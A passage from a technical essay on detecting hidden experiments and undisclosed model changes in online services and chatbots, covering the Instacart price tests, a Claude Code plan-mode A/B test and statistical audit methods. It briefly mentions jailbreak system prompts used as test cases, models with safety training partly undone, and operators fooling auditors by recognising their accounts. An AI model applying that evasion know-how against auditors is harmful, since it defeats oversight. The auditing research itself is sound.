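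The investigators needed twin controls less than a chatbot auditor would, because prices do not vary by chance the way a model's wording does. An ordinary price change during the hour-long session could still have caused a false alarm, but the volunteers took their screenshots at the end, and the prices formed a pattern that such a change would not easily produce. At the Target in Saint Paul, Minnesota, nearly all shoppers fell into one of seven groups, and everyone in a group saw the same price for every item.

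If Instacart had varied each product's price separately, such groups would hardly ever have formed. With 14 products and two equally likely prices for each, two shoppers would match on all 14 only once in 16,384 comparisons on average. Instacart therefore probably assigned whole sets of prices to shoppers, as in an A/B test.

Prices also weren't consistently low or high within a group. One shopper with the cheapest basket saw the highest price for peanut butter and for carrots. This fits an experiment, in which high and low prices have to appear in different combinations so that the retailer can separate their effects. Instacart told retailers on its website that small price changes across many stores create "an orthogonal array of data points". An orthogonal array is an experimental design that uses such combinations.

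The number of groups is probably a minimum. Each online test produced about 45 usable submissions, so a set of prices shown to 2% of customers would have had a 40% chance of reaching no volunteers.

### Why the prices differed

The investigation proved that people who looked at the same item in the same store at the same time saw different prices, but it could not prove why. The volunteers were not strictly matched accounts, because they differed in age, income and other traits that a company might use to set prices. The investigators therefore checked whether age, race, gender, income or past use of Instacart predicted the prices people saw. They found only small differences that chance could explain.

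With 193 shoppers, the investigators could easily have missed a weak link with a trait such as income. If the shoppers split evenly into higher and lower earners, the rule of thumb for A/B tests gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. They also had no record of how often the Safeway shoppers had used Instacart, and the investigators could not test traits they had not asked about.

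Patents held by Instacart and Eversight give some reason to wonder about those traits. Gardner and Gedye (2026) point out in *Same Cart Different Price*, a presentation of the same investigation, that the patents mention purchase history, age, household size and income. Instacart replied that the patents use "overly broad language to preserve optionality".

Instacart said that it assigned customers to price tests at random, by product category and location, and used no personal or demographic data. It also said that consumer brands advertising on Instacart may use behavioural data to decide whom to offer discounts. This reply confirmed that there were experiments, which the screenshots alone could not do. Instacart's website had also told retailers that "End shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment". The evidence that the experiments were adaptive is weaker, because the volunteers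 looked at each store once and could not see whether prices later moved towards those that had sold best. But Instacart advertised that its software could raise a store's sales by 1% to 3%, which it could do only if retailers acted on the results.

Instacart also disputed how much the tests mattered. It said that most customers saw the standard price and that only ten retail partners took part, all of which already charged more on Instacart. Target was not one of them and said it had no business relationship with the company. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices, added its own charge, and had been testing how large that charge should be.

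Gardner and Gedye counter the claim about standard prices with the finding that 92% of shoppers would have paid more than the lowest price, but both can be true. The 92% comes from one Safeway in Seattle, where 62% of shoppers saw a box of Wheat Thins crackers at $4.89, the highest of four prices. If $4.89 was the standard price, most shoppers saw it and the others got a discount. At the Target in North Canton, Ohio, by contrast, nearly 63% of shoppers got one of the two lowest totals. An auditor who sees only the prices can't tell which one the company would have charged without the experiment.

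The same difficulty affects the investigation's best-known figure, an annual cost of about $1,200 for a family of four, which is 7% of the $17,424 that Instacart estimates such a family spends on groceries. The 7% is roughly the gap between the cheapest and most expensive baskets, so a family would pay $1,200 more only if it always got the highest prices and would otherwise always have got the lowest.

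On 22 December 2025, less than two weeks after the investigators published their findings, Instacart ended retailers' price tests on its platform. Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers* adds that retailers and brands may still test promotions and discounts there. The volunteers had already seen discounts vary. At one Washington Safeway, they all saw a bottle of ketchup for $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price was $5.29, $5.34, $5.39 or $5.59, a difference that auditors would have missed if they had recorded only the price charged.

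### Reading the experiment on the user's device

An auditor doesn't have to compare users when the company sends the whole experiment to each of them. Reisman counted the tests that websites ran with Optimizely by reading each site's script, which listed the "audiences" into which the owner divided visitors and the experiments meant for each audience. A site had about 15 experiments on average, with two or three versions each. Reisman could read the assignment rule and the rarer versions from the script. An auditor using matched accounts would have to estimate the rule and might never see those versions.

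The scripts also contained labels that comparing pages would not have revealed. Connectify, which sells networking software, had grouped visitors from eight countries as "Countries that are Likely to Pay". Two charities, charity: water and the Human Rights Campaign, had experiments that changed the default donation. Reisman found headline tests at 17 news sites. PJ Media had tested "Judge Rules Sandy Hook Families Can Proceed with Lawsuit Against Remington" against "Second Amendment Under Assault by Sandy Hook Judge". These counts are too low, because the crawler visited only home pages and some publishers, including the New York Times, ran headline tests with their own code.

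In *Who's the guinea pig?*, Jiang, Martin and Wilson (2019) also investigated live tests on websites (cited in *Datasets for Online Controlled Experiments*, 2021). Willison (2019), in *Experiments, growth engineering, and exposing company secrets through your API*, described another leak, found by Jon Luca. Many apps fetch data from their company's servers through a private interface, and at some companies this interface returned a list of every experiment in progress. Luca used such lists to explore tests at Lyft, Airbnb, Pinterest and Amazon. Facebook and Instagram made their apps' traffic harder to inspect.

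A company can keep its experiments out of page scripts by choosing the variant on its own servers and sending only the result. Optimizely also sells a tool for this. *The Big Book of Experimentation Retail Edition 2023* (Optimizely, 2023) describes how Blue Apron, a meal-kit company, added the server-side tool to its original web tool and then ran more than ten times as many experiments a month. A researcher who read only the scripts on Blue Apron's pages would have missed this growth.

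### The Claude Code test

In March 2026, a user found traces of an experiment in an AI product in much the same way. In Claude Code's plan mode, the model describes what it intends to do, and the user can approve or reject the plan before the model changes any code. A developer paying $200 a month, writing as ramoz (2026), complained in *Please do not A/B test my workflow* that the plans had become strangely short. According to the developer's account in a copy of the Hacker News discussion on frontpage, a news-reading site, the discovery began when ramoz asked Claude why its plans had so little detail. Claude answered that it had been instructed to leave out context and keep plans under 40 lines.

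That answer was weak evidence, because a language model can invent an explanation for its behaviour. Even a correct answer could not have revealed an experiment, because Claude had access to its own instructions but not to those given to other users' copies. Then ramoz found the test in the program file on the developer's own computer.

AI Productivity's *Anthropic Is Silently A/B Testing Claude Code's Plan Mode on Paying Users* reports that the file contained a test with four variants, named "null", "trim", "cut" and "cap", which made plans progressively barer. The "cap" variant limited plans to 40 lines, banned sections on background, and told the model to delete prose if a plan was too long. When the user left plan mode, the program logged the plan's length, whether the user had approved it, and which variant had produced it.

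These details establish the variation and the measured response, two parts of the definition of an adaptive experiment, but not what Anthropic did with the results. AI Productivity interprets the purpose as testing whether shorter plans win faster approval. Faster approval does not necessarily mean a better plan, because users may also quickly approve a plan that has too little detail for them to object to.

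ramoz removed the technical details after a commenter pointed out that Anthropic's terms forbid users to decompile its software. Some commenters thought the test was ordinary product development. One objected that it would undermine any long-term study of Claude Code inside an organisation, because people could always blame a poor result on the wrong variant. Another replied that anyone who studies a language model already has to allow for answers that vary from one run to the next. Repetition does average out random wording, but with sticky assignment it only measures the same variant again. A study would need several accounts to deal with that.

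Comparing matched accounts could have revealed this test without anyone inspecting the program, because plan length is easy to measure. Two colleagues could have given Claude Code the same ten tasks and counted the lines in each plan. If one never got a plan longer than 40 lines and the other often got 80, they would have had good reason to suspect that Claude Code was working from different instructions for each of them.

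### Automated accounts

Assembling the Instacart volunteers took three organisations, which got usable data from fewer than half of them. Automated accounts are easier to multiply and control than volunteers. Until recently, researchers mostly ran these accounts with fixed rules, such as watching any video with a certain hashtag to the end. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026), AI agents decide what the accounts do instead.

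Researchers ran 1,120 accounts on the social network X from 5 November 2024, just after polls opened in the US presidential election, to 28 November. The accounts belonged to 14 personas, which combined traits such as age, education and political outlook. For each post, GPT-4o read a description of the persona and chose whether to like the post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. Each persona had 80 accounts. Twenty formed the baseline, and the rest were split into three groups of 20 that differed from it in apparent age, gender or location. To change the apparent gender, for example, the researchers changed the display name but kept GPT-4o's instructions the same.

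The effect of a changed sign k on persona p is

τ(p, k) = E[Y | sign k, persona p] − E[Y | baseline, persona p]

Here E is an average over accounts, and Y measures what each account was shown. For Y, Morosini and colleagues used the gap between X's algorithmic and chronological feeds in the share of posts of a given type, such as political or toxic posts. Both groups of accounts follow the same instructions, so a difference between them must come from how X treats the sign, not from older and younger people behaving differently.

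Averaged over all personas, the signs had little effect. Two of 18 estimates were significant at the 5% level, and neither remained so after a correction for the number of tests. Within single personas, 26 of 252 estimates were significant, when chance alone would produce about 13, and joint tests found effects on all six types of content. The same sign seems to have raised a type of content for some personas and lowered it for others, so the effects cancelled out in the average. Morosini and colleagues treat the results for single personas as exploratory because each group had only 20 accounts. An auditor who looked only at averages could similarly miss an experiment on a chatbot if the operator's algorithm sent warmer goodbyes to some kinds of user and colder ones to others.

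The groups of 20 identical accounts would also suit a search for hidden experiments. If X had been comparing two versions of its feed, each group would have been split between the versions, and an auditor could look for two clusters of feeds. Such a search works best when all the accounts act at the same moment, but that also makes them look like bots. The researchers started sessions at random times, partly to keep X from recognising and suspending the accounts.

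AI agents can also navigate websites that a fixed script could not. Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand (2026), in *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*, built an agent that goes through the forms Californians use to request their personal data from companies. It collects evidence and looks for dark patterns (designs that obstruct or mislead people). Such an agent examines one version of a form at a time, but an auditor could run it from many accounts to check whether some people get a harder form than others.

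### How long the findings last

Automated audits still take a lot of work and break easily. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, tried to repeat earlier studies of how TikTok chooses videos. The work took about nine person-months over five months. One earlier team's code was missing parts, and the link to another's no longer worked. TikTok changed the structure of its web pages several times during the project. It also banned five of the researchers' accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards. In Italy, it banned accounts so quickly that the researchers had to give up there.

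The study shows why twin controls matter. Each scenario used two bots at the same time, one as a control and one that behaved differently in a single respect, such as liking certain videos. In the baseline scenario, both bots did exactly the same thing. They watched 250 videos in each of four sessions, about a day apart. The researchers compared the videos by their hashtags, using the Jaccard similarity:

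J = hashtags that both videos have / all different hashtags on the two videos

If two videos have ten different hashtags between them and share two, their similarity is 20%. Similarity averaged only 10% between the feeds of the identical bots, compared with 35% in a 2022 study by Boeker and Urman. Without the identical bots for comparison, a researcher who altered one bot's behaviour and found 10% similarity might have concluded that this had greatly changed its feed.

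The main results also differed from those of earlier studies, which had found that following a creator influenced the feed most. Mosnar and colleagues found that watch time did. They could not tell how much of the difference came from TikTok's algorithm, its videos or the audit method. Some earlier bots had watched the videos they were supposed to like for less time than the others. When the researchers requested the new accounts' data under European privacy law, most of the likes and follows were missing. The same happened with ordinary accounts used only through the website, so TikTok's algorithm may have ignored those actions.

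The apparent effect of location also depended on how similarity was measured. Location had a very strong effect on the feed by Jaccard similarity. But when the researchers counted two videos as similar if they shared any hashtag or part of one, American control accounts were 80% to 90% similar to each other and about 65% similar to most accounts elsewhere. An auditor should therefore choose the measure before seeing the results, as an experimenter should.

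Mosnar and colleagues recommend repeated audits over a long period instead of single studies. Speed is even more important for detecting hidden experiments. The companion app can compare its two lines in ten days, so an auditor who spends five months preparing will find that every user now gets line B. The Instacart volunteers had an advantage because each test took only an hour.

### What is harder with a chatbot

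The companion app's two closing lines are unusually easy to audit because they are fixed sentences. A chatbot normally writes a new reply each time, so two accounts with the same instructions may never receive the same text. The auditor therefore has to collect many replies and test whether they differ more between accounts than within each account, whereas the Instacart investigators could simply look for a difference. Experiments that change something countable, such as the length of a plan or the number of questions in a reply, are easier to find than those that change only the tone.

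Conversation history creates a second difficulty. Two matched accounts may open with the same message but get slightly different replies. If each auditing agent then answers naturally, the conversations diverge, and the two users are no longer matched by the time they say goodbye. The auditor can partly prevent this by sending the same messages in the same order whatever the chatbot replies. But the conversation may then stop making sense, and the chatbot may react to that in ways ordinary users never see.

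Long-term memory makes matching harder. Real users may have talked to the companion app for months, while an auditor's accounts are usually new. Suppose the app has learned to send line A to new users and is now testing two other lines on long-term users. The auditor's accounts would all get line A, so the auditor would miss the experiment however many accounts they used. Volunteers could provide older accounts, but each would have a different history, so the auditor could not easily tell an experiment from personalisation. Opening pairs of accounts early and using both accounts in the same way would help, although each pair would gradually diverge as the app stored slightly different conversations for each account.

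Claude Code exposed the variants because part of the product ran on users' computers, but the companion app can keep its experiment entirely on its servers. If the variant is an instruction, asking the model about its instructions might still reveal it. Two users who repeatedly got clearly different answers would have some evidence of an experiment. But if the company is comparing two models with different weights, there may be no instruction to report.

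Matched accounts are best for finding experiments with sticky assignment and clearly different variants. They are poorly suited to finding single-user learning, in which the app tries both variants on the same person. Two matched accounts might then each get variant A on some days and B on others, as they would if the model chose its wording at random. To detect this kind of experiment, the auditor has to vary how the accounts respond and watch what the app does next.

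## Statistical tests for hidden variants behind a chatbot

To find a hidden variant, an auditor has to decide whether the replies to different accounts vary by more than chance would explain. Researchers have built statistical tests for a related problem, checking whether a company that sells access to a language model serves the model it advertises. Some are very sensitive, but they need changes to detect an experiment on users.

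### The null hypothesis

Suppose someone sends a prompt x after a conversation history h, from account a on date t. The chatbot draws its reply y from a probability distribution. The null hypothesis is that this distribution depends on the prompt and the history but not on the account or the date:

P(y | x, h, a, t) = P(y | x, h) for every a and t

Replies can still vary from one request to the next. But if 30% of the chatbot's goodbyes to one account end with a question, the same must be true for every other account with the same history, today and next week.

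An A/B test with sticky assignment violates the hypothesis because accounts in different groups get different replies. A bandit algorithm violates it when the mix of replies changes from day to day. However, the hypothesis can be true while an experiment is running. If the companion app chooses between lines A and B at random with equal probability at every goodbye, and has not yet acted on the results, every account gets the same mixture of lines on every date, so comparing accounts or dates cannot reveal the experiment.

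When the app acts on the results through Thompson sampling, line A's share of goodbyes falls from 50% on the first day to about 2% on the tenth. By the rule of thumb for A/B tests, an auditor needs about 14 goodbyes on each of those days to detect the drop. An auditor who starts on day 5, when the share is already 6%, needs almost 400 on each of days 5 and 10.

Replies also change over time for ordinary reasons. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes more than four months of hourly checks on 189 model APIs, the interfaces that other companies' software uses to send requests to a model. The results suggest that undisclosed changes are pervasive.

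*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheap way to run such checks. The method searches for short inputs to which a model has two equally likely first words, so that even a slight change to the model makes one of them more likely. It then sends five of these inputs three times each and compares the answers with earlier ones. Daily checks of 53 APIs over 23 days found eight lasting changes. One provider's public changelog confirmed that it had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model. At the prices of these APIs, hourly checks would cost about 52 cents a year per API.

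The method works best at temperature zero, a setting that chat apps rarely offer. It also can't identify why a model changed. A difference between dates is therefore weak evidence of an experiment, and an auditor has a stronger case if accounts differ on the same day.

### Comparing two sets of replies

Freely written replies may never repeat exactly, so *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) measures how similar they are with a kernel, a function that takes two replies and returns a similarity score. The paper's preferred kernel is based on the Hamming distance and counts the positions at which both replies have the same token. With words in place of tokens, "Good night, talk to you tomorrow" and "Good night, sleep well, my friend" match in two of six positions.

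To compare two accounts, the auditor calculates three averages. Let k₁₁ be the average similarity between two replies from account 1, k₂₂ the same for account 2, and k₁₂ the average similarity between a reply from one account and a reply from the other. The distance between the accounts, which statisticians call the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is

MMD = k₁₁ + k₂₂ − 2k₁₂

If both accounts draw their replies from the same distribution, the three averages are about equal and the distance is close to zero. If k₁₁ is 0.40, k₂₂ is 0.36 and k₁₂ is 0.30, the distance is 0.16.

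A permutation test shows whether chance could easily produce a distance that large. The auditor pools all the replies, randomly splits them into two groups of the original sizes and recalculates the distance. The auditor repeats this perhaps a thousand times, and the p-value is the share of random splits that give a distance at least as large as the original one. If the null hypothesis is true, it makes no difference which account a reply came from, so the original distance should be typical of those from the random splits.

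Suppose account 1 gets line A four times and account 2 gets line B four times. There are 70 ways to divide eight replies into two groups of four, and only two separate the lines completely, so the p-value is 2/70, or 2.9%. With three replies from each account, it would be 2/20, or 10%, so even a perfect separation would not be significant at the 5% level.

Gao and colleagues first tried their test on models they had altered themselves. Some had compressed weights, which made them cheaper to run, and others had a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in their word choice. The test compared continuations of 25 short Wikipedia passages, with an average of ten per passage from each model, and had a median power of 77.4%. For entirely different models, its power was 100%, except for some pairs within the Llama family, where it was about 75%.

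Researchers tested 31 commercial APIs that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave replies with a different distribution from those produced by the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

The reference replies can come from published weights, from the same API at an earlier date or, in a search for hidden variants, from another account. Retraining tends to change a model's output everywhere, even on text unrelated to the training. Gao and colleagues trained a Llama model briefly on computer code, and their test could detect the change in its continuations of Wikipedia text. If an app is comparing two differently trained models, the auditor may therefore not need to guess which conversations the training was meant to affect. But if the variants differ only in an instruction about goodbyes, the auditor's test conversations have to include a goodbye.

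The Hamming kernel can easily give misleading results because it compares replies position by position. "Well, good night, talk to you tomorrow" and "Good night, talk to you tomorrow" have no matching positions because the extra word shifts all the others. If an auditor's accounts have user names of different lengths, that alone could cause a false alarm.

### Comparing replies with a known model

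An auditor who has the model's weights can learn more from each reply. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one reply per prompt from the service being tested. The auditor runs a trusted copy of the advertised model on their own computer and generates 100 replies to each prompt. Every reply is scored by how far down its tokens fall in the trusted model's ranking of possible next tokens, from most to least likely. The auditor then records where the service's reply ranks among the 100, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the service runs the same model, its reply is equally likely to land at any rank, so the ranks should spread evenly over many prompts. The test measures how far they depart from that.

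Zhu and colleagues had a substitute model answer some share of the requests, and averaged the test's power over all shares from 0% to 100%. The average was 39% for a heavily compressed version of Gemma 2, compared with 21% for the MMD test. It was about 5% for lightly compressed versions of Gemma and Mistral, no better than the false-alarm rate.

The test did much better at detecting a hidden system prompt, an instruction that the operator places before the conversation, with average power between 86% and 90%. This is encouraging because the Claude Code variants also appear to have been instructions. But the hidden prompts tested were jailbreaks, meant to make the model abandon its safety rules, and they probably changed its replies far more than a limit on the length of a plan would.

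The rank test was also less sensitive to formatting. One provider's API left out the space at the start of each reply, and the MMD test flagged it every time. With the space restored, the MMD test's rate fell to 21%, close to the rank test's 19%.

Both tests assume that there is only one honest way to serve a model. In practice, companies choose different temperatures, discourage repetition to different degrees, and add their own default instructions. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, allow for such harmless differences. They use surprisal, the negative logarithm of a token's probability, which is high when the trusted model considers the token unlikely. Each reply gets the score

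z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ²

where s is a token's surprisal, H is the average surprisal the trusted model would expect at that position, and σ² is its variance. The sums run over all the tokens in the reply. The test has three steps:

1. It finds the temperature at which the scores of all the replies add up to about zero. This removes differences that affect every reply, such as a provider's choice of temperature.
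2. It counts the replies that still score above 3, which means they are very surprising even at that temperature.
3. It compares the count with a threshold. To set the threshold, the researchers ran the trusted model under 16 to 19 legitimate settings and took the highest count that any of them would normally produce.

For short replies from the model Qwen3.8-27B, the threshold was seven out of 200. The table shows how often the test, using 200 requests, detected a substitute for this model.

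| Substitute | Length of replies | 5% of requests | 10% of requests | 25% of requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model from another family | Short | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| Smaller model from the same family | Short | 29% | 83% | 100% |
| Previous version, from an outside provider | Short | 9% | 33% | 73% |
| Previous version, from the developer | Long | 0% | 0% | 7% |

In 13 of the 16 combinations of substitute, model and reply length, the test detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time. On 26 APIs that appeared to serve the advertised model, it raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits. But it failed almost completely in the last row, so a negative result does not rule out substitution by a close relative of the advertised model.

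Less specialised tests lose power when they have to allow for harmless differences. Mei and colleagues calibrated adapted versions of the MMD and rank tests on the same range of legitimate settings. When replies were short, neither test ever detected 10% substitution by the main substitutes. The earlier tests got much of their power from assuming that honest providers all serve a model in the same way.

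API-TAIL could also miss an experiment that tests one of the settings it treats as harmless. For example, an operator could give half its users a higher temperature to see whether livelier replies bring them back. API-TAIL would adjust for the temperature and not flag the change. It does detect some added instructions. When it tested an API that openly adds its own system prompt, it flagged the API in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% of audits with long ones.

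An auditor of a commercial chatbot usually has no weights to compare it with, and the company's own API is not a good substitute. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent the same questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the websites and the APIs. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the APIs on average, and changing the API's system prompts and settings did not reliably close the gap. An auditor who used the API as a reference could therefore reject the null hypothesis even if every user of the website got the same version. The remaining option is to compare users of the website with each other.

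### Looking every day without raising false alarms

An auditor who repeatedly checks an app over several weeks risks the same false alarms as a company that checks its A/B test every evening. Sequential tests avoid this problem, and some treat the evidence as winnings from a series of bets.

Suppose an auditor says goodbye from two matched accounts every evening and notes which reply is longer, ignoring ties. If the null hypothesis is true, each account is equally likely to get the longer reply. The auditor starts with $1 of imaginary money and each evening bets half of the current total that account 2 will get the longer reply. Winning multiplies the total by 1.5 and losing multiplies it by 0.5, so under the null hypothesis the auditor neither gains nor loses on average.

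The auditor rejects the null hypothesis if the money ever reaches $20. By Ville's inequality, someone who starts a fair game with $1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, however long they play. The auditor can therefore check every evening and decide whether to stop or continue, and the risk of a false alarm stays at or below 5%. Eight correct guesses in a row would turn $1 into $25.63, which is enough to reject. With one wrong guess, the auditor would need ten correct ones.

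The size of the bet affects how quickly the test works. If account 2 gets the longer reply 80% of the time, betting half the money usually reaches $20 within two or three weeks. If it does so only 60% of the time, betting half loses money in the long run, even though the difference is real. Betting a fifth would make money but take about five months to reach $20.

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a small neural network to choose the bets. For each prompt, a scoring program rates one reply from the original model and one from the current model between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. The network learns from earlier batches of scores how to bet on the next batch. It places each bet before receiving the scores it is betting on, which keeps the game fair.

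The auditor can also set a tolerance, ε, for differences too small to matter. The test then divides the winnings by e^ε in each round, so they grow over time only if the difference is larger than the tolerance. In the example with two accounts, a tolerance of 0.05 would reduce the $25.63 after eight correct guesses to $17.18, and the auditor would need a ninth correct guess.

Richter and colleagues tried the test on models whose safety training they had partly undone. With up to 2,000 prompts, it detected even the least altered versions of a Llama model in almost 80% of trials. It detected more heavily altered versions with a few hundred prompts. When nothing had changed, it reported a change less than 5% of the time, even after 4,000 prompts. They warn that the test can miss a change that appears only in rare situations, and that it needs a way to score the behaviour being tested. For example,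 a test of toxicity on general prompts could easily miss a new closing line in a chatbot's replies.

### Why the account is the unit of evidence

All of these tests treat requests as independent. This works if a provider sends each request to a cheaper model with 10% probability, since about 20 of 200 requests from one account will then be answered by that model. But an A/B test usually assigns each user to a variant. If 10% of users get a variant and keep it, either all 200 answers to one account will come from that variant or none will. Two accounts will be in different groups only 18% of the time, so even a perfect test that compared two accounts would miss the experiment in 82% of audits.

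The auditor therefore needs more accounts, not more requests. If a share s of users get the variant, the probability that none of k accounts do is (1 − s)^k. For a 95% chance of including at least one, this probability must be at most 5%, which gives

k ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − s)

For shares of 10% and 1%, this gives the 29 and 299 accounts mentioned earlier. A single unusual account is easy to dismiss as a fluke, so the auditor may want at least two accounts with the variant. A 95% chance of getting them requires 46 accounts at a 10% share and 473 at 1%.

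Wang and colleagues tested whether providers treated accounts differently, using only three accounts per provider. They asked 200 questions about social bias three times through each account. The differences in accuracy between accounts were not significant for any of the four models they checked, with p-values between 0.08 and 0.98. However, a sample of three accounts would include a variant served to 10% of accounts only 27% of the time, and one served to 1% only 3% of the time. The researchers say that their controls cannot rule out A/B testing.

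One of the 2025 faults in Claude accidentally created something like a hidden variant by sending requests to the wrong type of server. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that the fault affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, and that about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong server. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to InfoQ. Because the routing was sticky, some users could encounter the fault repeatedly while others never did. An auditor with a single account could therefore have sent hundreds of messages and found nothing. With nine typical accounts, the auditor would have had about a 96% chance of at least one encountering the fault.

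Treating requests as independent can also cause false alarms. Suppose no experiment is running, but the app remembers past conversations, so its goodbyes contain questions more often for some accounts than for others. On average, 30% of goodbyes contain a question, and this share varies between accounts with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. If an auditor compares two accounts with an ordinary test at the 5% level, the test finds a significant difference about 41% of the time with 100 goodbyes per account, and about 78% of the time with 1,000. The extra goodbyes measure the two accounts more precisely, but they don't show how much accounts normally differ.

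*When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) demonstrates a similar error in simulated surveys, where a language model plays a population of shoppers. The researchers split 50 wordings of a sneaker advertisement into two halves and tested which half the shoppers preferred. Both halves described the same product, so there was no real preference. Two standard tests nevertheless detected a preference more than 80% of the time at the 5% level, because they ignored correlations between the shoppers' answers. The error grew as the researchers added wordings and repeated answers.

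Dependence over time complicates testing even when an auditor has data on many people. *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing* (Huleihel and Refael, 2024) models a feed as a chain in which each item depends on the one before. Its test adds up the differences between each user's actual feed and a neutral reference feed. This handles dependence better than treating every item as independent evidence, but it requires the platform to supply both feeds.

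### Shuffling whole accounts

When an auditor knows how to group the accounts, the permutation test needs only a small change. To test whether new and long-term users get different goodbyes, the auditor can calculate the distance between the two groups' replies, then shuffle the accounts between groups while keeping each account's replies together. Ten accounts in each group allow 184,756 different divisions, which is enough for the test to produce a small p-value. Collecting more replies from each account makes the measurements more precise but does not increase the number of divisions.

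In a search for a hidden experiment, the auditor doesn't know which accounts are in which group. But if assignment is sticky, an account that stands out in one session should stand out in the same way in the next. A test can use this as follows:

1. The auditor opens matched accounts, switches off their memory and sends the same messages from all of them at the same time, collecting perhaps 20 replies from each.
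2. The auditor repeats the session a day or two later.
3. For each session, the auditor calculates the MMD between every pair of accounts, then measures how strongly the distances in the first session correlate with those in the second.
4. The auditor shuffles the second session's batches of replies among the accounts, keeping each batch whole, and calculates the correlation again. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a correlation at least as high as the real one.

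This comparison is a Mantel test. It does not assume that the replies within a batch are independent, because it shuffles each batch as a whole. If a server fault affects one account for an hour, that account will look unusual in one session but probably not in the other.

Suppose only one of 29 accounts has the variant. Its replies are clearly different in both sessions, while the other 28 accounts get much the same replies as each other. A shuffle returns the unusual batch to its own account one time in 29, so the p-value is about 3.4%. One account with the variant can therefore be enough if it stands out clearly in both sessions. If two of the 29 accounts have the variant, the p-value falls to 1 in 406. With only three accounts, as in the check by Wang and colleagues, there are six ways to assign the batches, so the p-value cannot be lower than about 17%.

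The two sessions should be close together because the experiment may end between them. The accounts also have to stay matched, since differences in what the chatbot remembers from the first session could make some accounts stand out in the second even without an experiment. Wang and colleagues guarded against this by disabling memory, opening a new chat for each question and deleting stored conversations. Disabling memory may be impossible in a companion app, where remembering the user is part of the product.

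A significant result shows that some accounts consistently get different replies, but even with twin control accounts, it can't distinguish an experiment from a staged roll-out.

### Where the tests fail

Small differences in tone are hard to detect. Suppose one variant of a companion app is slightly warmer, so that a reader would call 55% of its replies warm instead of 50%. By the rule of thumb, telling two accounts apart would take about 1,600 replies from each, and making one account stand out among 29 would take more. A user who talks to the app once a day would need over four years to receive that many goodbyes. The Hamming kernel makes the task harder because it compares words rather than warmth. The auditor could have another model rate the warmth of each reply, but trying warmth, length, humour and flattery until one is significant would be p-hacking.

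Testing many prompts separately makes a false alarm more likely. Wang and colleagues compared the websites with the APIs in 63 combinations of model and benchmark. If there had been no real differences and the tests had been independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level would have been 96%. They used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. With this procedure, a single significant result among the 63 would need a p-value below 0.0008.

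Such corrections are especially demanding for a test that shuffles accounts. With one unusual account among 29, the p-value can't fall below 3.4%, so the result can't be significant after a correction for even two prompts. With two unusual accounts among 46, it can fall to 1 in 1,035, which is low enough to test about 50 prompts if the auditor divides the 5% threshold equally among them. The auditor can also combine all the prompts into one distance and test it once, as Gao and colleagues do, but if only the goodbyes differ, the other prompts will dilute the difference. It is often better to pick the most promising prompt from a first round of data and test only that prompt on new data.

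A non-significant result is weak evidence that everyone gets the same version. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies Gao and colleagues' test to resellers that claim to offer official models, and cautions that passing does not certify a reseller as honest, because the test covers only the samples collected. A chatbot could pass on 25 history questions and still be testing two ways to say goodbye. None of these methods can detect an experiment if the operator recognises the auditors' accounts and gives them all the standard version.

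## Testing whether a system learns from how people respond

If two matched accounts keep getting different closing lines, the companion app is varying its behaviour, but it may not be learning anything. The company could have split its users by account number a year ago and never looked at the results. To detect learning, auditors have to control how their accounts respond to the app as well as compare the app's replies.

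### The null hypothesis of no adaptation

The tests for hidden variants assume that replies don't depend on the account or the date. A test for learning needs a second null hypothesis, that later replies do not depend on how people responded to earlier ones:

P(y | x, c, r) = P(y | x, c) for every r

Here y is the app's reply, x is the user's current message, and r is the record of how people responded earlier. The legitimate context, c, is everything the company openly says the app takes into account, such as the current conversation, the user's settings and facts she has asked it to remember. If the hypothesis is true and x and c are fixed, whether people came back after line A or line B has no effect on the reply.

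Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014), in *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, studied the same kind of question for websites, such as whether Google uses a person's visits to car sites to choose her ads. They proved that someone who sees only a system's inputs and outputs can't detect such use with certainty. They also proved that a system uses an input in this sense exactly when the input has a causal effect on the output while other inputs stay fixed. A randomised experiment can therefore provide strong evidence of such use, though not proof.

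### Rewarding a line at random

Auditors can test for single-user learning in three steps:

1. They open 40 matched accounts and flip a coin for each to decide whether it will reward line A or line B.
2. For two weeks, all the accounts follow the same script. After the line it rewards, an account sends a friendly answer and comes back the next day. After the other line, it leaves without answering and stays away for an extra day.
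3. After a day's pause, every account opens a fresh session and sends the same messages at the same time. The auditors count which closing line each one gets.

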